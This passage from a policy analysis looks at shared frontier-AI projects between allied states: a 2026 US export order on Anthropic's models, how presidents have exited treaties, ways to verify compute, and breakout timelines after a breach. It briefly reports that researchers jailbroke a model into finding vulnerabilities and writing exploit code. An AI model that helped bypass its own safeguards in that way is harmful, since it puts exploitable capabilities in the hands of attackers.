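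An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, sooner than courts decide most lawsuits. A partner state with a good legal case might win only after the cut-off had harmed it, or never get a ruling because the government had already changed its policy.

#### The reasons

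According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued its order after seeing a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including older and weaker ones, and found they could do the same. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the order a misunderstanding.

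The government's supporters gave a different account. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Semafor also cited one unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer notes that Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

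Politics may have played a part too. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons, and Fortune (2026) noted that Trump had called the company an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Sacks denied any connection. Without the evidence behind the letter, outsiders can't tell a real emergency from a pretext, and neither could the governments whose citizens lost access.

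Unlike in the atomic case, no government had promised anyone a share of Fable 5 before the cut-off, and no new leader had come to power. The same president had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on new models. But fear that secrets or capabilities would reach a rival contributed to both cases. A security scare is therefore a likely occasion for a breach, and partners could ask for an agreed emergency procedure, such as a suspension that lapses after ten days unless a joint panel sees the evidence and extends it.

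#### Who got access back, and on whose terms

Representatives of several countries discussed wider access with Lutnick over dinner on 15 June, at the G7 summit in France. A diplomatic source told Reuters that the "trusted partners" they talked about could be countries or companies. When Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, the phrase referred to a list of organisations. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the exemption extended to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

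Anthropic described the approved organisations as American. A foreign engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 while hospitals and power companies in allied countries had to wait. After the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still arranging with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners.

Washington also got commitments in return for lifting the order. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's final letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company had already offered officials early access to its most capable systems, along with computing power to test them. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Foreign governments were not party to these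 terms, even though the terms affect what their citizens can use.

#### What the allies did about it

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded that it was never a good idea to have only one option (Veja, *Proibição de uso por estrangeiros dos modelos da Anthropic tem fragilidades*). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight" (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). The European Commission's spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (The Decoder). More than 100 cybersecurity executives and researchers asked Washington to revoke the order because it took tools away from allied defenders as well as American ones.

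These reactions are the sort of penalty that comes with a reputation for breaking promises, but they seem to have been too slow to matter much in June. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a European plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years. The plan was already public when the order came, and the Commission had not confirmed how Europe would finance its wider technology package. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. A head of government with two years left in office would face few of those later consequences.

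### How often states go back on their commitments

Promises are usually stronger than a few bad episodes can make them look. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,546 formal withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every twenty ratifications. Some of those states were only leaving an old treaty to join its replacement.

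Exits from international organisations are rarer still. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined 493 organisations in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019) and found about 200 withdrawals since 1945, fewer than three a year. States were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had diverged from those of other members, or after an important member had left. Nationalism was not the main driver, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had expected nationalist governments to account for many of the withdrawals.

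By these figures, a 20% chance of repudiation by each new government looks far too high. But states mostly sign agreements that require little of them, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 to explain the high rate of compliance with treaties. Both counts also leave out states that stay in a treaty but ignore it.

Military alliances are a harder test because keeping the promise can mean going to war. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) found that when war came, states honoured their alliance commitments about 66% of the time before 1945 and about 22% from 1945 to 2003. These rates probably understate how reliable allies are, because aggressors tend to attack countries whose allies look unlikely to help, and dependable alliances prevent the wars that would have tested them.

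Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied how changes of leader affected alliances from 1919 to 1989 in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They counted only changes in which the new leader relied on different groups in society for support, as when a party of landowners gives way to a party of workers. In non-democracies, such a change made the state more likely to break its alliance. In democracies it made little difference, perhaps because leaders there answer to a broader public and have to get changes past legislatures.

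This is encouraging for offers from democracies, but it covers only one way an offer can fail. Truman belonged to Roosevelt's party and inherited his supporters, and the promise to Britain still collapsed. The June 2026 order involved no change of leader. The alliances in the sample also didn't give one member the chance to become so strong that it no longer needed the others. This suggests that partners may worry too much about the next election and too little about a growing lead or a security scare.

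### What American law lets a president do

The United States is the most likely leading state, so its law matters more than the averages. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't specify who may end one.

President Carter tested this in December 1978, when he announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave with a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and a district judge ruled that Carter needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. An appeals court reversed that ruling. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, on 13 December 1979, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was political and that courts should stay out of it. Justice Powell thought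 the case had come too early, because Congress had not formally opposed the president. The treaty ended on schedule less than three weeks later.

Congress kept part of the US promise to Taiwan in law. The Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979 commits the United States to make defensive weapons available to Taiwan, and it has remained in force under every president since. It doesn't commit the United States to fight, and presidents have varied in how much they sell, but no president can repeal it without Congress.

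The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had no such support. The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment, not a treaty or an executive agreement, and never sent it to the Senate as a treaty because it would almost certainly have failed there. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, and all the American sanctions were back by November. Iran had already shipped out most of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and it had no American court or legislator to appeal to. The senators' warning predicted the deal's future better than its text did, so partners in an AI project could learn a lot by asking the opposition what it would do with their agreement.

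#### Notice periods and attempts to forbid withdrawal

Congress tried to slow the president's withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A December 2019 law required the government to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the United States left six months later, when the treaty's own notice period ended. In September 2020, Justice Department lawyers argued that the 120-day requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's power over treaties. No court settled the question. The next president, Joe Biden, did not rejoin the treaty.

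The treaty's notice period delayed the president by six months, while the statute did not delay him at all. Other governments could see whether the United States observed the notice period, and ignoring it would have openly violated international law.

A notice period can decide whether a country leaves an agreement, as it did with the United States and the World Health Organization. In July 2020 the Trump administration gave the one year's notice required by the 1948 resolution in which Congress approved joining. Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, six months later. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. This time he was still in office when the year ended, and the United States left in January 2026. The 1948 resolution also required the country to pay what it owed for the year before leaving, but according to the organisation,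 about $260 million remained unpaid.

A notice period protects partners best when it is longer than the time a government hostile to the agreement has left in office. Under a treaty with a four-year notice period, the next president would always get the chance to cancel a withdrawal. The leading state would resist such a long wait for the same reasons it wants to be able to leave.

Congress's strongest attempt so far to stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty alone concerns NATO. Under a law of December 2023, a president may not leave the alliance, or spend money on leaving, without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. Marco Rubio, later Trump's Secretary of State, was one of its sponsors. Powell's reasoning in 1979 suggests that a court would take a case under this law more seriously, because Congress has now formally opposed a withdrawal by the president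 alone. A president would probably respond with the argument the Justice Department made over Open Skies. The law also doesn't oblige a president to defend an ally or keep troops in Europe, so he could abandon much of the alliance's purpose without formally leaving it.

In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, 31 of them connected with the United Nations. The 66 included the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. He told agencies to stop participating in or funding the UN bodies as soon as the law allowed. A partner that relied on American money or staff would be affected well before any formal exit.

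| Form of the promise | Example | What ending it took | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, only access through a company | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One letter | Hours |
| Secret executive agreement | Quebec and Hyde Park | Reluctant officials, then an Act whose authors mostly didn't know of it | Sixteen months after Roosevelt's death |
| Public political commitment | Iran nuclear deal | A presidential announcement | Up to six months for sanctions to return |
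| Treaty or membership with a notice period | Taiwan, Open Skies, World Health Organization | A notice from the president | Six months to a year, and one exit cancelled |
| Law requiring early warning to Congress | Open Skies | The administration ignored it | None |
| Law forbidding withdrawal | NATO | Two-thirds of the Senate or a new Act | No court has ruled on it |
| Executive agreement that a statute authorises | US–UK agreement of 1958 | Nobody has ended it | In force since 1958 |

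Presidents observed the notice periods they had promised to other countries, and no court in these cases stopped a president who wanted to leave. The two most durable promises, the arms for Taiwan and the nuclear agreement with Britain, were the two backed by statutes. Both also suited most presidents, so the statutes weren't the only reason they lasted.

Statutes can prevent sharing as well as protect it. The 1946 Act stopped presidents from sharing for twelve years, and the export-control law of 2018 gave Lutnick the power he claimed in 2026. That law would still apply under a treaty to share a frontier project, so a president could leave the treaty in place while his Commerce Secretary refused the partners a licence. Before they close their own projects, partners should therefore want Congress to pass a statute that exempts them from export licences for the shared models. The exemption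 should cover their engineers working inside the project and stay in force until Congress repeals it.

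## Can compliance be checked well enough to release the next stage?

Even partners protected by a treaty and a statute need to know whether the leading state is withholding a better model. In a staged transfer, inspectors have to find out before the next stage begins.

Inspectors must confirm that the leading state delivered what it promised, such as a model, guaranteed access or a shipment of chips. Partners can do much of this themselves by running the model, sending it requests or counting the chips. Inspectors must also confirm that the leading state did not hold back anything, such as a stronger model or an undeclared data centre. This is much harder, because inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

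A staged schedule depends on partners being able to find what the leading state has held back, because they can't respond to a breach they don't know about. The leading state could deliver every item on time and receive the partners' engineers and equipment while running its best model at an undisclosed site. In the sample schedule, the partners would then close their own projects at the fifth stage, believing they had equal access.

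### How often inspectors must catch a breach

The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose nobody knows when the invented ten-part game will end, and *d* again measures how much a gain at the next stage counts. Holding something back for one stage earns the leading state an extra 0.3 (0.9 instead of 0.6). Getting caught costs it 0.2 at every later stage (0.4 instead of 0.6), which is worth 0.2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. If inspectors catch the breach with probability *f*, honesty pays when

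*f* ≥ 1.5(1 − *d*)/*d*

The table uses the same values of *d* as the step-size calculation, starting at 0.9.

| Chance per stage that the leading state stops needing partners | Chance of detection needed per stage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 40% | Even certain detection is not enough |

The required chance of detection, about one in six (17%), is modest, but it rises quickly if the leading state is extending its lead over its partners. False alarms also raise it. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach at one stage in ten and the partners ended the exchange each time, the required chance would rise to 35%, because the leading state would gain less from complying.

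### What each method can find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between checking declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone. Three use technology (features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). It treats satellite images as a supplement. The table lists methods roughly from least to most intrusive.

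| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | When it could be ready | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site computes | Now | The size and location of sites |
| Chip registry | Where new chips go | Smuggled chips and those sold earlier | Now for new chips, if the few manufacturers cooperate | How many chips each owner has |
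| Data-centre inspection | Missing or extra chips at listed sites | Unlisted sites, and activity between visits | Now | Layout, equipment and security |
| Records of what chips computed | Secret training at listed sites | Unlisted sites | One to several years | Possibly code, data and models, if the privacy protections fail |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Projects with few, loyal staff | Within a year | Whatever the staff reveal, including methods |
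| Intelligence | Potentially any breach | Hard for outsiders to judge | Now, for states with capable services | Whatever its spies can steal |

#### Satellites and power records

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why satellites can find only data centres above a certain size. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

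Power records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also use electricity around the clock, and a state could generate its own. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW, and they note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. Hiding a site under the sea is also technically possible, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it demanding and recommends combining several detection methods.

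Finding a data centre doesn't show whose models run there. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, has said that even a perfect analysis of a site might not identify its users, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

#### Counting chips

A registry would record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. This is feasible because TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

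Inspectors could start visiting listed data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough form of inspection, which includes taking sample chips apart and watching constantly for deception, is not yet feasible.

#### Accounting for what the chips did

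A listed data centre is also a good place to hide a training run. Under compute accounting, the operator records every job, and inspectors check that the chips had too little time left over for a secret one. Suppose the leading state hosts 5 million H100s, each averaging 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit on outside training in MacAskill's draft treaty, would take only 1.3% of their yearly capacity. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for nearly 99% of that capacity.

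Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the records by re-running some of the declared jobs at a data centre that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that takes a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a site. If inspectors later ask, the operator must show that its declared jobs would produce the same traffic. The fingerprints themselves reveal little, but the method doesn't detect undeclared sites.

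If a data centre's operator has promised only to run finished models, inspectors could limit the connections between its groups of chips instead of reading its records. A large training run needs to pass much more data between these groups than answering users in text does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with ones that carry 100 megabytes a second. This might take about a year.

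Most of the other technical methods are further off. Baker and colleagues think determined states could get around monitoring devices and on-chip features until engineers make substantial progress. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects a serious effort could make checks on data centres possible within a few years.

#### People

If 200 people know about a hidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them does. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that people act independently, which they would not, since a government would choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. A hidden project will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

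Partners would depend most on human sources to detect better algorithms, because researchers can develop them without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on such research, including some for finding covert projects. But an interviewer who asks about algorithms in enough detail to expose a lie will also learn how the algorithms work.

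National intelligence services can look for all of these breaches without permission. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective they would be, and point out that third parties would have trouble checking the services' claims. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood technical intelligence with noise and disinformation, which would make human agents more important. In a shared project, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also be investigating the United States partly with American intelligence.

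### How MIRI's draft treaty combines them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and both countries could carry out their own checks.

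The draft relies mainly on finding chips rather than buildings. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips using sales records, power data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers' reports. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to be at a monitored site, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s would take about four years to carry out 10²⁴ operations.

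A cheater might link many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that the draft did not adequately address this, but argues that the authorities would catch such an operation.

Compliance would be harder to check in a shared project than under MIRI's ban, which treats any very large training run as a breach. A shared project would carry out such runs all the time, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the leading state had told its partners about each one and given them the resulting model.

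### The smallest hidden cluster that would matter

Suppose the partners' main fear is a secret run of 10²⁷ operations completed within six months. At the same speed per chip as before, this would take about 129,000 H100s and 168 MW of power. If algorithms again become three times as efficient every year, the cluster needed to train an equally capable model would shrink by two-thirds annually.

| Years after signing | H100s needed | Power | Chance of finding the site |
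|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129,000 | 168 MW | High, since hiding a site this large is difficult |
| 1 | 43,000 | 56 MW | High, unless the state hides it deliberately |
| 2 | 14,000 | 19 MW | Fairly high, unless the state hides it deliberately |
| 3 | 4,800 | 6 MW | Low from satellite images |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2 MW | Very low, since it looks like an ordinary building |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements. They think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and they acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit for satellites rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

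The leading state could also avoid detection by satellite on the first day by splitting the 129,000 chips among 26 sites, each drawing about 6.5 MW. But it would then have to keep all 26 hidden, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a secret cheater loses if it is discovered even once. If each site independently had a 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. If each had a 2% chance, the figure would be 41%.

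A registry that tracked every new chip would slightly slow the shrinking of the hidden cluster, because the cluster would have to use ageing chips from before the agreement. The registry would not affect the algorithms, and in a shared project the leading state's engineers would know all the latest ones.

Those engineers may not need to train a model from scratch either. If the leading state kept a copy of the shared model, it could train that copy further and use the improved version itself. MIRI's draft separately limits such further training to 10²³ operations. A hundred H100s, which fit in a 12-metre shipping container, would reach that limit in about 23 days. MIRI chose its limits cautiously, so this might not produce a much better model. But satellites would not find the container, so partners would have to rely on engineers inside the project noticing that the leading state was using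 a model they didn't recognise.

### What governments have begun

Governments have done more to regulate their own companies than to inspect one another. The UN brief notes that laws and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China require AI developers to report on their systems, but warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

The United States has also tried to find out where its chips go. Guidance from the Commerce Department's BIS helps companies recognise buyers who plan to divert chips illegally. A June policy brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy chips. This gap would make a registry harder to set up, because nobody knew exactly how many chips the subsidiaries had bought, and the Commerce Department allowed firms that had bought them without a licence to keep using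 them for the time being.

Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

1. Governments test frontier models.
2. They develop a network of national AI safety institutes.
3. They agree on safeguards through international summits.
4. The agency begins monitoring whether countries follow the safeguards.
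5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Governments have begun the first two phases, but no state appears to have let another carry out even a trial inspection of a frontier data centre. Partners would need something like the fifth phase by the second stage of the sample schedule. Belfield also suggests getting countries to accept inspectors by selling advanced chips only to those that comply. That would put little pressure on a leading state whose own companies design the chips.

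More ambitious steps are still proposals. IFP wants the US government to coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, fund verification research through its defence and science agencies, and have its intelligence services develop ways to monitor other countries' computing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised American AGI project develop verification technology itself. Partners would welcome the research but should test any resulting device, since the project would be designing the tools used to inspect it.

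### Optimists, pessimists and a possible test

The most detailed optimistic case is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. Its critics often dispute whether inspectors could find enough of the chips, but the published estimates differ less than they first appear to.

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
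| Existing chips that would stay hidden | 1.5%, from the Plan A team, or about 300,000 today | About 5%, or a million, from Koopmanschap and Barten |
| What a hidden project could achieve | It couldn't keep pace with open projects | A site of up to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed |
| Cost or readiness of equipment | Single-digit billions of dollars to start | Years of research before most methods work |

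The 1.5% comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The optimistic views on pace and cost come from an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, which also puts about 99% of AI computing in large data centres that states could declare. The warning about years of research comes from Scher and Thiergart, though they think many agreements could be verified now if governments allowed enough access. Public sources locate much less of the world's AI computing, with Epoch AI estimating that its database covers 45%, within a range of 30% to 78%.

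Even 300,000 chips would be more than twice what the secret run in the example needs. The Plan A team also estimated how much AI computing China could divert before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quote a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, with a middle estimate equal to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. That many H100s could complete the 10²⁷ run in about 15 days. The team is relaxed about this because it expects the monitored projects to have over 100 million by then.

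The two sides disagree mostly about whether partners should care how powerful a hidden project is or how far it lags behind the open one. For a shared project, I find the optimists more persuasive about secret training from scratch, since a project with 1% of the chips should fall behind, but less persuasive about a hidden copy of the shared model, which would start level with the original.

Governments could at least measure how many chips they can find. Inspectors could pick 1,000 serial numbers at random from manufacturers' sales records and try to inspect each chip in person. About 15 would be missing if the optimists are right and about 50 if the pessimists are. But some missing chips would be broken or resold, and a country that agreed to this test probably wouldn't be hiding a cluster.

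A blind search would be harder to cheat. One government could build 20 decoy sites of different sizes, with the right power supply and cooling but no chips, and challenge its partners to find them. If they found all 20, they could be 95% confident of missing fewer than 14% of similar sites. Finding only half would still be enough in the earlier calculation if the leading state had a 10% chance per stage of no longer needing its partners, but not if it had a 20% chance.

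Governments have to judge for themselves how much risk to accept, because no test can settle that question. During the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, since seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake and inspections were also a chance to spy. The two governments gave up on inspections and banned only the tests they could detect from outside. Partners in an AI project could likewise make the exchange depend only on steps they can check. They would then refuse to close their own projects in return for a promise that no hidden project exists.

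## How much time and value partners keep after a break

Suppose inspection works and the partners learn of a breach on the day it happens. The leading state occupies the data centres on its soil, which hold half of the project's 10 million chips. It cancels the foreign engineers' passes, stops signing chip licences and withholds its share of the key to the weights.

Under six-of-nine rules, the eight partners can still run their own chips and decrypt the shared model while the licences on the American chips lapse. This protects them only if the seized chips stay locked, the leading state can't quickly rebuild what it has lost, and the partners' copy of the model doesn't soon become outdated.

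### Locks in the hands of the host

A host state can work on a seized chip in its own laboratories for as long as it likes, and published research gives partners little assurance that a lock would hold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes RAND's conclusion that "more research is needed" on keeping such locks secure when an adversary has physical possession of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that engineers have not yet tested anti-tamper techniques extensively on the high-performance chips used for AI.

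According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a state could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing the same to thousands would be economically implausible. A bigger danger is that someone builds a weakness into a whole production run before the chips leave the factory.

A large training run needs so many chips that a state gains very little by unlocking a few of the ones it seized, but a few may be enough to extract the weights. Partners can therefore expect good locks to delay large-scale use of the seized chips, but they shouldn't rely on the locks to keep the weights secret.

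Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that show evidence of tampering from those that respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends tamper evidence as the realistic standard, comparing it to nuclear inspection. Such evidence deters a state that hopes to cheat unnoticed, but not one that has already expelled the inspectors. After an open breach, only an enclosure that disables the chip still restrains anyone.

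If such an enclosure works, a leading state that forces it open ends up with a chip it can't use. The partners don't get the chip back either, since the host can always unplug or destroy hardware on its territory.

A chip with a lapsed licence and an unbroken seal is idle but undamaged. The partners can offer to license it again if the leading state returns to the agreement, which gives them something to bargain with.

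### Retraining the model and replacing the chips

If the seized chips still work but the leading state has no copy of the weights, it has to train the model again. Retraining costs much less than developing the model did. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went to work such as experiments and generating data.

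The engineers who stay behind already know how those experiments turned out. If a company put its whole research budget into repeating a year's final runs, it would need about five weeks if those runs took the same share of the budget as at OpenAI, and about twelve if they took the same share as at MiniMax. These figures are closer to a minimum than a forecast, because three companies are a small sample and a single run can't always use every chip at once.

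Actual runs take longer. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that recent large runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, often took up to 90 days, and that runs were getting about 30% longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that they have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. At those rates, a large run in late 2026 would take four to five months. In the earlier example, the leading state needed 100 days on the 5 million chips it had seized. Three to five months is a reasonable range, though losing foreign operators could lengthen the run.

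If the leading state started a 100-day training run on the day of the breach, three-month chip licences would lapse just before the run finished, and the state would need other chips to complete it.

Building new data centres is slow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest American sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days. Epoch expected its successor, Colossus 2, to hold the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, so it would take three or four sites of that size to replace the equivalent of 5 million H100s.

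The leading state would also need chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of them, two years to upgrade a chip factory significantly and four to five years to build a new one. If the partners cut off supplies, each of these would take longer.

But a government in a hurry would probably take chips from somebody else. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips are in American data centres. The state could use a working site almost at once. Moving chips into an empty building might take roughly 150 days, the time Epoch AI assumes between finishing a roof and starting operation.

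The table adds up these figures to show how soon the leading state could run a model as good as the shared one without anyone's consent.

| What the leading state has after the breach | What it must do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Working project chips and a secret copy of the weights | Nothing | Days |
| Working project chips, no copy | Retrain the model | 3–5 months |
| Locked project chips, other chips at home, a secret copy | Take over the other chips | Days to 5 months |
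| Locked project chips, other chips at home, no copy | Take over the other chips and retrain | 3–10 months |
| No usable chips and no copy | Build data centres, find chips and retrain | 15 months to 4 years |

Locks on the project's chips give partners at most a few more months if the leading state has plenty of unlocked chips. To reach the last row, partners would need locks on nearly every advanced chip in that state, including those owned by companies outside the project.

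### Breakout time against response time

The table gives the minimum time partners should plan for. Breakout takes longer because the leading state must also get beyond its partners' power to respond. How much longer depends on what the partners can still threaten.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, applies the idea to a pause in AI development and argues for two to three years. The main reason is uncertainty, because enriching each kilogram of uranium takes a predictable amount of work, while each new AI model may help to build the next one faster. A plan for three years could yield only one, but a plan for one year could yield only four months.

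A pause could reach that target by allowing only older models or fewer chips. A shared project has much less room to do so, because its purpose is to train the newest models on as many chips as the members can afford.

Partners therefore need responses that take effect within months.

| Response | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Decrypt the shared weights and run them on partners' chips | Days or weeks after six governments agree |
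| Let the leading state's chip licences lapse | Within a week or three months, depending on the licence |
| Cut off chip supplies | Weeks for finished chips, a year or more for equipment |
| Train a new model on partners' existing chips | 4 months if they link their sites, 8 months at the largest site |
| Build a data centre and then train a model | 16 months to more than 4 years |

Only the first two are reliably faster than a leading state can retrain. None is fast enough to stop a state with a secret copy and working chips, but the first would leave the partners running the same model. A partner with no chips of its own is in by far the worst position, since it would need more than a year to use anything its engineers had learned.

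A lawful exit would give partners more time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes twelve months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During those months, the departing state must remove its large chip clusters under supervision. The draft's commentary also mentions placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a member left. In twelve months, partners in a shared project could retrain a model and perhaps build one data centre at record speed. They can't count on getting notice, though, because a state planning to seize the project won't give any.

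Such a state would also prepare, perhaps by starting training or stockpiling unlocked chips before the breach, and each month of preparation would take a month off the times in the table. After the breach, the old rules might still bind the partners' own chips, which is the risk Aarne and Petrie see in hardware-enforced agreements. Partners could replace those rules faster by agreeing beforehand on the ones their chips will follow after a breach, so that six governments only have to sign them.

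#### Why the margin shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a country has to respond to a secret advance. In the model, two countries pause AI development, and the one that is six months behind secretly starts again. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader. It learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so the country needs 12 months to catch up.

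Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it can catch up. In an illustrative calculation where computing power doubles every six months, a follower that cheats after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months. An agreement that promised to detect and respond to cheating within a year would therefore be adequate at signing but too slow a year later.

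Gan assumes a 12-month response time for a breach by the leading state instead of calculating one. But the reason the margin shrinks also applies to a shared project, where the number of chips on the leading state's soil multiplies every year even if that state keeps every promise. Three-month licences might be short enough in the first year but too long by the third.

Gan's model also suggests how long the partners would need to catch up if their refusal to renew licences brought the leading state to a halt. If they were six months behind but had equal computing power, they would need 4.4 months. With the much weaker research programme of Gan's standard follower, they would need 12 months. They would probably learn less from a leading state that had expelled their engineers, and removing that learning from Gan's equation altogether raises the 12 months to about 20.

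### How an escrowed copy ages

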